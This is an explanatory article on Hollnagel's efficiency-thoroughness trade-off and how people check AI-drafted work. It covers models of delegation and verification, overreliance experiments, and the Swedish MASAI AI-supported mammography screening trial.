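# The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off when AI speeds up routine work

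## Hollnagel's efficiency-thoroughness principle

The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO) principle is the claim from safety research that, when time is limited, people and organisations practically always trade the resources they spend on preparing and checking an activity against the resources they spend on doing it. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel treated the idea most fully in his 2009 book, *The ETTO Principle*, but Vinson (2006), in *Failures and ETTO*, had already taken it from the research pages that Hollnagel kept at Linköping University in Sweden.

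The trade-off matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems now draft X-ray reports, legal briefs and computer code that a person then has to check and approve. Faster drafting frees time, which people can spend on checking more closely and searching more widely for problems, or on producing more reports, briefs and code. The principle doesn't determine which they choose, and people often choose by habit, without noticing that they have a choice.

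### Definition and corollaries

In slides for an air traffic audience, Hollnagel (2013) called thoroughness "time to think" and efficiency "time to do". Thinking covers recognising the situation, choosing what to do and planning it, while doing covers carrying out the plan. *Understanding and using the ETTO principle* (Hounsgaard, 2018) gives stricter definitions for use in hospitals. Thorough people go ahead only when they are confident that the conditions are right for the activity to reach its goal without an unwanted outcome. Efficient people use just enough resources to reach the goal with a result that others will accept. These resources include time, money, materials, staff and mental effort.

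It follows that nobody can maximise efficiency and thoroughness at once, and that no activity is likely to succeed without a minimum of each. *Push and Pull* (2009), AeroSafety World's review of the book, retells Hollnagel's example of a wild bird looking for food. The bird has to lower its head to find food and raise it to see predators. If it only did one of these, it would starve or be eaten.

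When circumstances make output the priority, people cut thoroughness until they meet the output goal, and when safety is the priority, they cut efficiency until they meet the safety goal. However, efficient work usually depends on earlier thoroughness. For example, a surgeon can work fast with instruments that somebody laid out carefully beforehand.

In 2009, Hollnagel considered the trade-off specific to living beings and the organisations they form. In his view, a machine makes it only if its designers build it in, and then uses an algorithm rather than a rule of thumb. It is debatable whether this view fits a language model that varies how long it reasons before answering. The question matters less when a person signs off on the work before it takes effect, because that person still decides how long to spend checking it.

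### The everyday rules

People seldom experience the trade-off as a decision. It shows up in small remarks they make to themselves or to colleagues, which Hollnagel collected as "ETTO rules" and grouped as work-related, individual and collective.

Hounsgaard lists seventeen work-related rules. Many justify skipping a check because of appearance or past experience, such as "It looks fine", "It is normally OK, there is no need to check" and "It looks like a Y, so it probably is a Y". Others are about a lack of time or resources, such as "We must get this done" and "There is no time (or resources) to do it now". Two rely on other people's checks: "It will be checked later by someone else" and "It has been checked earlier by someone else".

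The individual level covers habits of mind, such as confirmation bias (looking for what one expects to find) and ways of coping with too much information. Someone with too much to read may skip some of it, skim all of it, put it off until a quieter time, or ignore whole categories. On the collective level, organisations meet production targets and remove redundancy. The Human Diver's *Being Efficient?* (2022), an article for scuba divers, explains two other collective rules. Under "negative reporting", staff report only what goes wrong, and managers take silence to mean that all is well. In a "double bind", the official policy puts safety first, but everyone understands that production takes priority when the two conflict.

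The rules about other people's checks matter most here because they determine how useful a cross-check (a second look at the same work by another person or system) is. Hounsgaard describes how a Danish health service handles a patient's CT scan. The hospital staff follow an agreed procedure and put only the main finding about suspected cancer in the heading of the scan report, leaving out incidental findings. The general practitioner (GP) reads only the headings, which saves time for other patients and has always worked. The physicians at the spine centre are supposed to assess the scan before admission, but they normally look at the referral and the patient's age instead, because they have a target to assess all referrals the same day and reason that the hospital and the GP have already checked. Each shortcut is sensible as long as the others in the chain aren't taking one too, but together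 they could let an incidental finding pass through without anyone acting on it.

### Eleven minutes an hour

Hollnagel gives an example of a shortcut in air traffic control. When an approach controller at Frankfurt greets an arriving aircraft, the standard phrase takes about 4.7 seconds. The controller names the radar unit, confirms that the aircraft has been identified, clears it for a named arrival route and approves high speed. The everyday version takes about 3.0 seconds, which saves 1.7 seconds. It keeps the call sign, the route and the words "high speed", drops "identified", "cleared" and "approved", and adds a friendly regional hello.

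Each arrival needs about 14 transmissions, leaving aside the pilots' readbacks, and at peak times more than 50 aircraft arrive in an hour. So:

- 14 transmissions × 50 arrivals = 700 transmissions an hour
- 700 transmissions × 1 second saved = 700 seconds, or more than 11 minutes an hour

Hollnagel counts a saving of only one second per transmission, less than the 1.7 seconds in the example. If every transmission took 4.7 seconds, the 700 transmissions would fill about 55 minutes of the hour, leaving pilots five minutes to read everything back. At 3.0 seconds each, they would fill 35 minutes. At that volume of traffic, the short phrase looks more like the only way to get through the hour than like laziness. However, Hollnagel gives no count of misunderstandings under either phrase, so it is unknown whether saving time this way leads to more of them.

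In the book, Hollnagel treats saved time like the eleven minutes as slack, which people can hold in reserve for surprises or use to think about and improve how they work. On that view, a shortcut in one place can free time for care in another. The time can also be used for the fifty-first aircraft, and pressure to turn savings into more output is common. The goals of the European programme discussed in Hollnagel's slides were three times the capacity and ten times the safety at half the cost.

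### Why a shortcut becomes an error afterwards

Hollnagel calls such trade-offs normal and necessary. The best evidence that they are necessary is the work-to-rule, a mild kind of strike in which employees follow every written procedure to the letter. Unions use it because output drops at once. The drop shows that the procedures don't describe how the work gets done on an ordinary day.

Trade-offs nearly always succeed. Hollnagel retells a case from a 1931 manual on industrial accidents, in which a circular-saw operator pushed a board past the blade with his fingers instead of the push stick provided and lost his thumb. He had done the same thing about twenty times a day for three months, more than 1,500 times, without injury. Hollnagel concludes from cases like this that failures grow out of the same processes as successes. Investigators who find a shortcut in the one event in 10,000 that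 goes wrong would also find it in many of the other 9,999 if they looked.

Hollnagel therefore complains that employers and the public expect people to be both efficient and thorough, and then, in hindsight after an accident, expect them to have been thorough on the one occasion when it mattered. Patient Safety Solutions' *ETTO’s* (2009) recounts a medical case from the book. A farmer with a diagnosis of stomach cancer wanted chemotherapy soon, to be ready for the hay season. The oncologist, who saw 35 other patients on the day of the first visit, was about to leave for a two-week conference. They scheduled treatment before the final pathology report was in. The report apparently arrived before the treatment began, but it gave the diagnosis of lymphoma in small type on the second page, while the oncologist's original diagnosis was in large type on the first, and the pathologist did not phone.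 The farmer received the wrong drugs and died after five months. Each choice had an ordinary reason, and on most days the first diagnosis would have been right.

Hollnagel even says that making a trade-off is "never wrong in itself". That is fair, since nobody can avoid trade-offs, but a particular one can still be bad. If fetching the push stick took the saw operator five seconds a cut, he saved about two hours in three months by not fetching it. A foreman could have worked out before the accident that saving two hours was not worth risking a thumb.

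### Thoroughness at handovers

If everyone tried to be thorough all the time, output would collapse, and Hollnagel doubts that safety would reliably improve. Constant efficiency would also put the system at risk, perhaps quite soon. In the book, he recommends that managers insist on thoroughness selectively, where work passes between parts of a system and that handoff is known to be critical to both productivity and safety.

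The reason for this choice is that people depend on each other's work. People who take a shortcut in their own task usually know it and can make up for it later. The person who receives the work does not know, and is likely to apply the rule that someone has already checked. In the chemotherapy case, the failure occurred at such a handoff, between the pathologist and the oncologist. A similar failure occurred on a flight described in the same book, which Patient Safety Solutions also retells. The crew of an old sightseeing aircraft with unreliable fuel gauges measured the fuel with a dipstick before flying. One day most of the fuel was in the auxiliary tanks, the reverse of the usual arrangement, and the briefing mentioned this without emphasis. The pilot asked whether the technician had dipped the main tanks. The technician truthfully answered yes, but this did not establish that the tanks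 held enough fuel. The engines failed shortly after the flight began, and the crew made a successful emergency landing.

In *Efficiency and thoroughness trade-offs in high-volume organisational routines*, Grant and Guthrie (2017) studied how receptionists at eight general practices in Scotland and England passed prescription requests to doctors for signature, a handover that happens hundreds of times a week. They drew on 1,787 hours of observation and 62 interviews. Two of the practices served deprived areas and handled about 2,000 requests a week each. One let an experienced secretary issue and amend a wide range of prescriptions with minimal oversight from doctors. The other sent a doctor every request that lacked prior authorisation or raised a problem. Workload pushed most of the faster practices towards speed, but it evidently did not determine by itself how carefully a practice checked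 requests.

Grant and Guthrie also correct Hollnagel's view that safety depends on thoroughness alone. In these practices speed protected patients too, because late prescriptions delay treatment and doctors have less time for other patients when they spend it on signatures. Grant and Guthrie still judged the speed-focused routines riskier overall. However, they relied on observation and interviews and did not count prescribing errors, so their evidence cannot show how much riskier those routines were.

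### When saving effort means more tests

Laboratory testing in primary care shows the principle at work without AI. In *Efficiency over thoroughness in laboratory testing decision making in primary care*, Duddy and Wong (2021) drew on 145 documents to explain why doctors order so many tests and why their habits differ so much. They concluded that clinicians have heavy workloads and tend to regard laboratory tests as trivial, so they order tests by rule of thumb and save their thinking for other decisions.

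In this setting, the efficient choice is usually to test more. Ordering a full panel takes less thought than picking the tests a patient needs. Agreeing to a patient's request is quicker than explaining why the test would be pointless, and it avoids an argument. A more thorough doctor would often order fewer tests, which would spare some patients the anxiety and further investigations that false positives cause.

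Anyone who only counted tests would have seen the number rise and concluded that people were being more careful, when they were being less careful. The same mistake is possible wherever a check takes less effort than the thinking it replaces.

Duddy and Wong acknowledge that the documents varied in quality and that they could not tell from the data which of the many explanations mattered most. They also could not tell whether clinicians who resist the pressure to test were deciding more thoroughly or had merely adopted a rule of thumb against testing. This gap is especially awkward for the principle because ordering more tests and ordering fewer can both count as efficiency.

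### Putting the principle to the test

That flexibility is the main weakness of the ETTO principle. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always find a moment when somebody saved time, but the same shortcut counts as sensible adjustment if the work succeeds, and a delay with bad consequences counts as too much thoroughness. Because the principle fits every outcome, no single outcome is much evidence for it. Patient Safety Solutions, in an otherwise friendly review, called it "a great concept looking for a useful application" and expected it to be most useful for designing processes, before anything has gone wrong.

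In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) make a similar criticism of their whole field. They argue that its leading theorists, Hollnagel among them, seldom turn their ideas into testable models, and that industry adopts the ideas before there is evidence for them. They take their standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a line of research makes progress when it predicts something new and at least some of the predictions come true. They do not discuss the ETTO principle by name, but their criticism applies to it. The remedy is to decide what to measure, and what each possible result would mean, before looking at the outcome.

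Four measures are enough to track the time freed by AI assistance. An item is one finished unit of work, such as a report, a court filing or a pull request (a proposed code change that others can review).

Time per item is all the human working time spent on an item, including checking. Checks per item is the number of second readers, source look-ups, reviews or minutes of scrutiny each item gets. The laboratory study is a reason to ask what each check consists of as well. Missed errors per item is the number of errors that pass sign-off uncorrected. The number of items is how many the same staff complete in a fixed period.

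| Measure | AI buys thoroughness | AI feeds efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Falls by less than the AI saves, or stays level | Falls by all that the AI saves, or more |
| Checks per item | Rise | Stay level or fall |
| Missed errors per item | Fall | Stay level or rise |
| Number of items | Stays about the same | Rises |

Missed errors are the hardest of the four to count. A team that checks less finds fewer of its errors, so it will record fewer even as its work gets worse. A reliable count needs a later or independent source, such as patients' diagnoses over the following years or an outside audit of a sample.

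Real results may mix the two columns, and some mixtures improve both output and checking. Suppose a worker has 2,400 minutes a week and finishes 100 items, each with 18 minutes of drafting and 6 of checking. AI cuts the drafting to 8 minutes per item, which frees 1,000 minutes. If all of that time goes into checking, each of the 100 items gets 16 minutes of it. If it all goes into output, the worker finishes about 171 items with the same 6 minutes of checking each. With 10 minutes of checking per item, the worker finishes 133 items, so both checking and output increase. The principle allows this because it only rules out maximizing both at once.

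The rate of missed errors can also fall while their total number rises. If the worker with 171 items a week misses 3 errors per 100 items instead of 4, each item is less likely to contain a missed error, but about five errors a week get through instead of four.

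## Why faster work can lead to less checking

A worker whose drafting time falls from 18 minutes to 8 has ten more minutes for checking, but no new reason to check. As AI drafts improve, checking is less likely to find an error, so the worker has less reason to do it.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker in this position mathematically. The worker is rational and knows exactly how often the AI is wrong, so whatever goes wrong in the model can't come from laziness or automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants).

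### A model of delegation and checking

For each task, the worker chooses the probability d of handing it to the AI and the effort s, between 0 and 1, to spend checking what comes back. A worker who catches an error discards the AI's output and redoes the task by hand. If the worker alone gets the task right with probability w and the AI with probability a, then:

success = (1 − d)w + da + d(1 − a)φ(s)w

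These terms cover the worker getting it right by hand, the AI getting it right, and the AI getting it wrong but the worker noticing and then redoing the task correctly. The function φ(s) is the probability that checking with effort s reveals an error that is there. The effort that all this takes is:

cost = (1 − d)W + d[A + V(s) + (1 − a)φ(s)W]

Here W is the effort of doing the task by hand, A is the effort of running the AI, which is usually negligible, and V(s) is the effort of checking. W appears again at the end because a worker who finds an error has to redo the task. The worker gains from a correct result, loses from a wrong one, and chooses d and s to get the best balance after subtracting the effort.

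Checking has diminishing returns in the model. A quick read catches the glaring errors, but subtle ones take recalculation, a look at the sources or a call to an expert. The worker therefore stops when the benefit of checking a little more no longer exceeds the effort. That benefit is proportional to the AI's error rate, 1 − a, so it shrinks as the AI improves, and the worker checks less.

Workers do the task by hand, delegate it to the AI and check the output, or delegate it without checking, depending on how efficiently they do the task themselves and how good they are at finding the AI's errors. Their payoff changes linearly with how much they delegate, so they delegate either always or never, and a tiny change in ability can reverse that choice.

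That jump can take a worker from careful work to no scrutiny. People who do a task by hand look at every part of it, but if one of them becomes slightly slower at it, the best choice can switch to delegating without any check. In the basic model, workers who already delegate gradually check less as their skill at finding errors falls, until they don't check at all. But checking can also stop suddenly if getting started takes a lot of work or the first bit of effort finds little, for example because the worker has to locate and open the sources before catching anything.

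### How the worker gains and the institution loses

In the paper's main example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65% right. Getting a task right rather than wrong is worth 14 units to the worker (a benefit of 8 plus an avoided loss of 6) and 26 to the institution (14 plus 12). The institution also counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a burden on itself.

A hypothetical worker is poor at spotting AI errors, and doing a task by hand takes effort worth 1.5 units to them. Delegating it without checking saves that effort but lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. The worker loses 1.4 units from the lower chance of success, so they gain 0.1 overall. The institution loses 2.6 units and gets back 0.45 in saved effort, which leaves it 2.15 units worse off. Skipping the check is sensible for the worker because the institution bears most of the loss from the extra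 errors.

A better AI can even lower the quality of the work. Suppose another worker, equally poor at spotting errors, is faster and needs only 1.0 unit to do the task by hand. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, delegating would save that 1.0 unit but lose success worth 1.4 units, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, the loss shrinks to 0.7 units and the worker switches to delegating. The share of tasks done right then falls from 75% to 70%. Huang and colleagues find this effect among workers who are efficient at the task but bad at finding the AI's errors. Workers who are good at finding errors produce better results with AI than without it.

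Time pressure and overconfidence in the AI both make the losses more common. A time limit can leave workers unable to do the task manually or check the AI's work thoroughly, so their only option is to delegate without checking. Workers who believe the AI is right 70% of the time, when the true figure is 65%, delegate in more cases where the institution would prefer they didn't.

Little data supports the model so far. The paper fits it to data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. With AI, the clinician spent about a third less time per case and agreed with the experts on all 14 possible findings in 15 cases, compared with 17 without AI. That is the direction the model predicts, but a difference of two cases could easily be due to chance.

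### Four times fewer AI errors, half as many missed

The next calculation uses the paper's functional forms but is not in the paper. It shows what share of an improvement in AI reaches the finished work.

Assume a worker who is good at finding errors and for whom the task costs 2.5 units by hand. Catching an error gives this worker a 75% chance of gaining 14 units, at the price of redoing the task, so it is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8 units. Checking with effort s costs s and catches an error with probability 1 − 1/(1 + 2s). If the AI makes an error in a share e of all items, then:

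- Net gain from checking: 8e[1 − 1/(1 + 2s)] − s
- Best effort, where the slope of that gain is zero: (1 + 2s)² = 16e
- Missed errors as a share of all items: e/(1 + 2s) = √e/4

| AI error rate | Best checking effort | Share of AI errors caught | Missed errors per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.68 | 58% | 14.8 |
| 8.75% | 0.09 | 15% | 7.4 |
| 6.25% | 0 | 0% | 6.25 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 35% to 8.75%, it makes a quarter as many errors, but missed errors only halve because the worker cuts checking by 87%. (This count excludes mistakes the worker makes when redoing an item.) If the institution then doubles the number of items, as many errors get through as at the 35% error rate, while the worker's total checking effort is only about a quarter as much. Below an error rate of 6.25%, the worker stops checking and every AI error passes.

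An institution that keeps its volume constant still comes out ahead, even though its staff check less.

How much a better AI reduces missed errors depends on how checking finds them. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, assumes that each extra minute of checking cuts the chance that an error is still unfound by the same proportion. If the worker then checks for the optimal time, a better AI makes the work faster but doesn't change the share of drafts with a missed error until the AI is good enough to leave unchecked. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 to fix and 600 to deal with if missed, and the share of drafts with a missed error is about 0.85%.

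### Learning the error rate

Workers don't know the AI's error rate and learn about it mostly by checking. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who learn whether an AI answer is correct only if they verify it. If they accept it unchecked, they get a vaguer and more optimistic impression of its accuracy. People who cut back on checking therefore lose evidence that might persuade them to resume.

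Collecting that evidence takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that an AI's error rate is below the 0.85% in Lijo's example, a worker would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

Trusting the AI too much also reduces the time recorded on a timesheet. If the worker in the example believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it actually does, each task takes about 12 minutes less, but the extra missed errors turn that saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes, possibly of someone else's time. Distrusting the AI by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes. These figures apply when the AI is wrong in more than 8.5% of drafts.

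Lijo tested the prediction on AI reviewers, which checked figures in short company briefs against official filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewers checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief than when they had the true rate. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they had the true rate. People might react less sharply than AI reviewers to a number in their instructions.

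### Illustrators who stopped early

An experiment with illustrators shows people weighing further effort against its return, much as these models assume. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) had 219 professional and student artists each draw two illustrations for passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes for each drawing. Of these artists, 168 could use an AI image generator for the second drawing, and a randomly chosen control group of 51 worked without AI both times. Each artist received 100 yuan and competed for prizes of up to 10,000 yuan.

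The artists recorded their screens or desks while they worked. The researchers took a snapshot of each drawing every 15 minutes, and at least five experts scored each image from 0 to 100 without knowing whether the artist had used AI. Technical problems spoiled some of the videos, leaving usable ones from 146 artists.

With AI, quality rose quickly and then levelled off. Artists who used the tool averaged 53 points after 15 minutes, a score that took them an hour to reach without it. Each further 15 minutes of work without AI improved the drawing until the two-hour mark, but with AI the improvement was indistinguishable from zero by the one-hour mark. Among artists who worked the full 150 minutes, AI made no significant difference to quality.

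Many artists stopped working when their drawings stopped improving. Access to AI cut the average working time by 24 minutes. Without AI, most artists worked up to the time limit, but with it, a second cluster finished after about an hour. Their willingness to trade time for quality apparently had not changed. Artists were about 3 percentage points more likely to stop if their drawing had improved by 10 points less in the previous 15 minutes, and this relationship was similar with and without AI.

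The experiment is good evidence that people stop early when further effort is no longer worthwhile, but not that stopping early made the drawings worse. Average final quality rose slightly, by an amount that could be chance. Chen and colleagues emphasise that 36% of the artists produced a worse drawing with AI and that most of them had also spent less time on it. But if AI made no difference, about half of the artists would be expected to score lower on the second drawing than on the first. Based on the paper's percentages, about 83% of the artists whose quality fell had cut their time, compared with about 73% of those whose quality rose.

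An illustrator can see whether the last fifteen minutes improved a picture, but a lawyer who spends that time checking citations and finds no errors can't tell whether there were any to find. After a run of clean checks, checking can feel like wasted effort, even if the next error would be very serious.

### Savings that exist only in the forecast

Sometimes AI frees less time than people think. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 401 American adults to predict how long 24 short tasks would take. Another 836 people did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, in a chat window. The tasks included naming an Olympic medalist, explaining how to boil an egg and summarising a long article. The researchers dropped wrong and careless answers to compare only adequate work.

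Participants expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds per task on average. People with AI were no faster overall and took about 58 seconds longer than forecast, while forecasts for working alone were off by less than three seconds. AI saved 26 seconds on average on the harder tasks. On a logic problem, however, people expected it to save more than two minutes but took nearly two minutes longer with it. They spent much of the extra time reading the model's long and confusing answers.

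People with AI did find the work easier, rating their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that this ease helps explain the inflated forecasts, but the study design can't confirm this because one group made the forecasts and another did the tasks.

The gap can be larger in professional work, where someone has to review the result. Lijo compares two figures for GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic professional tasks. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. In the accompanying paper, the speed-up from GPT-5 was between 1.12 and 1.39 times once an expert had reviewed each output and redone the failures.

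Managers use forecasts of how much time AI will save to plan workloads. If they assign extra work to fill that time and the forecast was too high, staff have to cut time from something else. Checking is the easiest thing to cut, because a finished report looks the same whether or not anyone has checked it.

### The law of stretched systems

Even when AI does save time, staff may have to fill that time with more work. Hollnagel and David Woods, another safety researcher, call this the law of stretched systems: every system operates at the limit of its capacity, and as soon as something improves, such as the technology, people use the improvement to work at a new intensity and tempo.

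In the model of the single worker, workers check less because checking has become less worthwhile to them. The law adds that workers in a stretched system may no longer have time to check as carefully as before, even if they want to.

In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang describe the pressure on experts who approve AI drafts. With AI, someone with little knowledge of a subject can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert needs hours to read and correct. Meanwhile, managers expect work that used to take days or weeks to be finished in hours. One senior manager told them about a plan to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go".

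Tate and Yang estimate that writers used to do about 80% of the work on a document and reviewers 20%, and that these shares have now reversed. The reviewer's share can rise without more reviewing per document. If writing falls from 80 hours to 5 and reviewing stays at 20, the reviewer's share rises from 20% to 80%. Reviewers become overloaded when writers use the 75 hours they save to produce more documents. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, makes the same point with a simple model. As long as people have to inspect a fixed share of the AI's output, doubling the output doubles the checking time. A better AI can reduce the time per page, but only automated checks, such as software tests, let output grow without a proportional increase in people's checking time.

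Tate and Yang rely on a panel discussion and on conversations with people in business, so they can't say how often reviewers let things through. The law is also too sweeping if it means that every organisation uses every improvement to produce more. The two equally busy practices in Grant and Guthrie's study show that organisations have some choice.

### Telling people to be careful

After something goes wrong, managers often remind staff to check more carefully. In *Caveat promptor*, a post about programming with AI agents on the blog Surfing Complexity, Lorin Hochstein argues that such reminders don't improve reliability because they don't change the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. Software engineers adopt AI to finish sooner, and if reviewing the AI's code took as long as writing it, there would be no point in using the AI. They may be sceptical at first and review everything closely,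 but with experience they learn where the AI tends to go wrong and concentrate on those places. Eventually they miss an error somewhere else, and it contributes to an incident. Someone then reminds them that AI makes mistakes, but they still have the same incentive to finish sooner.

If staff overestimate the AI, they should check more when they are told its true error rate or when errors have worse consequences for them. Telling them to "be careful" gives them no error rate and doesn't make checking any quicker. The same is true of the permanent notice in a chat window that the AI can make mistakes. In the model of Huang and colleagues, rewarding checking works better. If the institution can observe checking and rewards it, more workers check what they delegate, and fewer of them do worse work with AI than without it.

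### When AI makes checking cheaper

The same reasoning predicts more checking when AI reduces the time and effort needed to find out whether its output is correct. In the worked example, suppose the AI's error rate is 8.75% and better tools halve the time and effort each unit of checking takes. The worker's best amount of checking then rises from 0.09 to 0.34, and missed errors fall from 7.4 to 5.2 per 100 items. The total time and effort that go into checking also rise, because much more checking is now worthwhile. The worker now stops checking only when the AI's error rate falls to about 3.1%, rather than 6.25%. In Lijo's model, making checks easier also reduces missed errors, whereas a more accurate AI on its own mostly saves time.

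*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments that tested the idea with 731 online participants. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

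When the AI suggested only an exit, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, which they could easily solve themselves. The researchers then made checking easier by highlighting the AI's route on the maze, so a wrong suggestion appeared as a line through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. Describing the route in words ("left, up, right") didn't help, because following them on the maze took too much effort. In a small additional test, the highlight turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

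People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In the last experiment, they valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to use and when the mazes were harder. These results suggest that people skip checks partly because checking takes too much effort for the benefit it brings, and employers and designers can change that balance.

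The explanations in the maze experiments always exposed the error, but a language model can also write a convincing justification for a wrong answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people judge answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers deliberately made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group checked the answers against the full article, another against the three most relevant paragraphs, and another against an AI-written explanation.

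People checked answers faster with the paragraphs or the AI's explanations than with the full article. Those with the paragraphs judged about as accurately as those with the full article, but those with the explanations caught fewer of the wrong answers. The researchers had instructed the AI to justify each answer, which somewhat biased the test against the explanations, although the AI sometimes argued against a wrong answer. The researchers think the full article may still be the safest source for checking complicated answers.

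Easy checks can also be shallow. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with chatbots, 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once. But participants treated a single agreeing source as enough, and some checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot again.

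## Breast screening in Sweden, where AI replaced most second readings

A hospital department in southern Sweden found more cancers when it dropped most second readings of screening mammograms (X-rays of the breast). Two radiologists there normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) of more than 100,000 women, an AI system first scored the mammograms of half the women, and a second radiologist read only the mammograms with the highest score.

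### Double reading and interval cancers

European screening programmes generally use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Difficult cases can go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. Nearly all the women are healthy, so the second reading seldom finds anything new. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which the second reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about one per 2,300 mammograms. The second reading also takes up the time of radiologists, who are scarce in many countries. The UK has 30% fewer than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

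The second reading is not fully independent, because in the region where the trial took place, the second radiologist can see what the first one decided. Even before AI was introduced, the second radiologist could follow the rule "It has been checked earlier by someone else" and read less carefully.

Some cancers get past both radiologists. An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. Lång and colleagues report that in earlier studies, 20–30% of interval cancers had already shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. The interval cancer rate overstates the number of missed cancers because some grow after the mammogram, but it doesn't depend on radiologists noticing their own mistakes.

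### How the trial worked

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the procedure for the women in the AI group:

1. An AI system called Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its settings should put about a tenth of all examinations at each score.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 go to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 go to two. The riskiest 1% or so get an extra flag.
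3. The radiologist knows the score from the start but examines the images without further help. Only at the end does the radiologist switch on the AI's marks, which highlight suspicious areas in examinations that scored 8 or more.
4. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her or refers the case to a consensus meeting. For flagged examinations, the instruction is to recall the woman unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

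Between April 2021 and December 2022, the hospital's image system randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to ordinary double reading without AI. The same 16 radiologists read images from both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's to read. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues followed the women for two years and published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines these results with the earlier ones and with the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

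| Measure | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

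With AI, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

### "12% fewer" interval cancers

The trial mainly tested whether many more interval cancers occur with AI-supported reading. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. This is a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one.

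The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate with double reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported reading passed narrowly, because the top of the interval was just below the limit of 1.20. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and an 18% increase would mean about 17 extra cases in a group of this size.

Some news reports, such as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, presented the 12% difference as an established reduction. Lund University's wording, "12 per cent fewer", accurately describes the counts of 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, but a difference of 11 could easily be chance. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel called the difference non-significant but still saw a role for AI-supported reading. There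 were also fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types with AI (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues report this only as a description.

The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, but it comes almost entirely from the extra cancers found at screening. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, while only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Chance may explain part of this gap. If it doesn't, then without AI most of the extra cancers would have been found at the next screening, later or never. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm is overdiagnosis, and it exposes a woman to unnecessary treatment.

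The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring about overdiagnosis. With AI, radiologists found 58 more invasive cancers of up to 20 millimetres, but no more of the low-grade, non-invasive kind that is most likely to be harmless (three in each group). However, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. In Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says the team plans to study the next screening round. If the AI mainly helped radiologists find cancers earlier, that round should turn up fewer.

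### Why fewer readings found more cancers

The score concentrated the second readings where the cancers were. Lång and colleagues broke down the results for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

| AI score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

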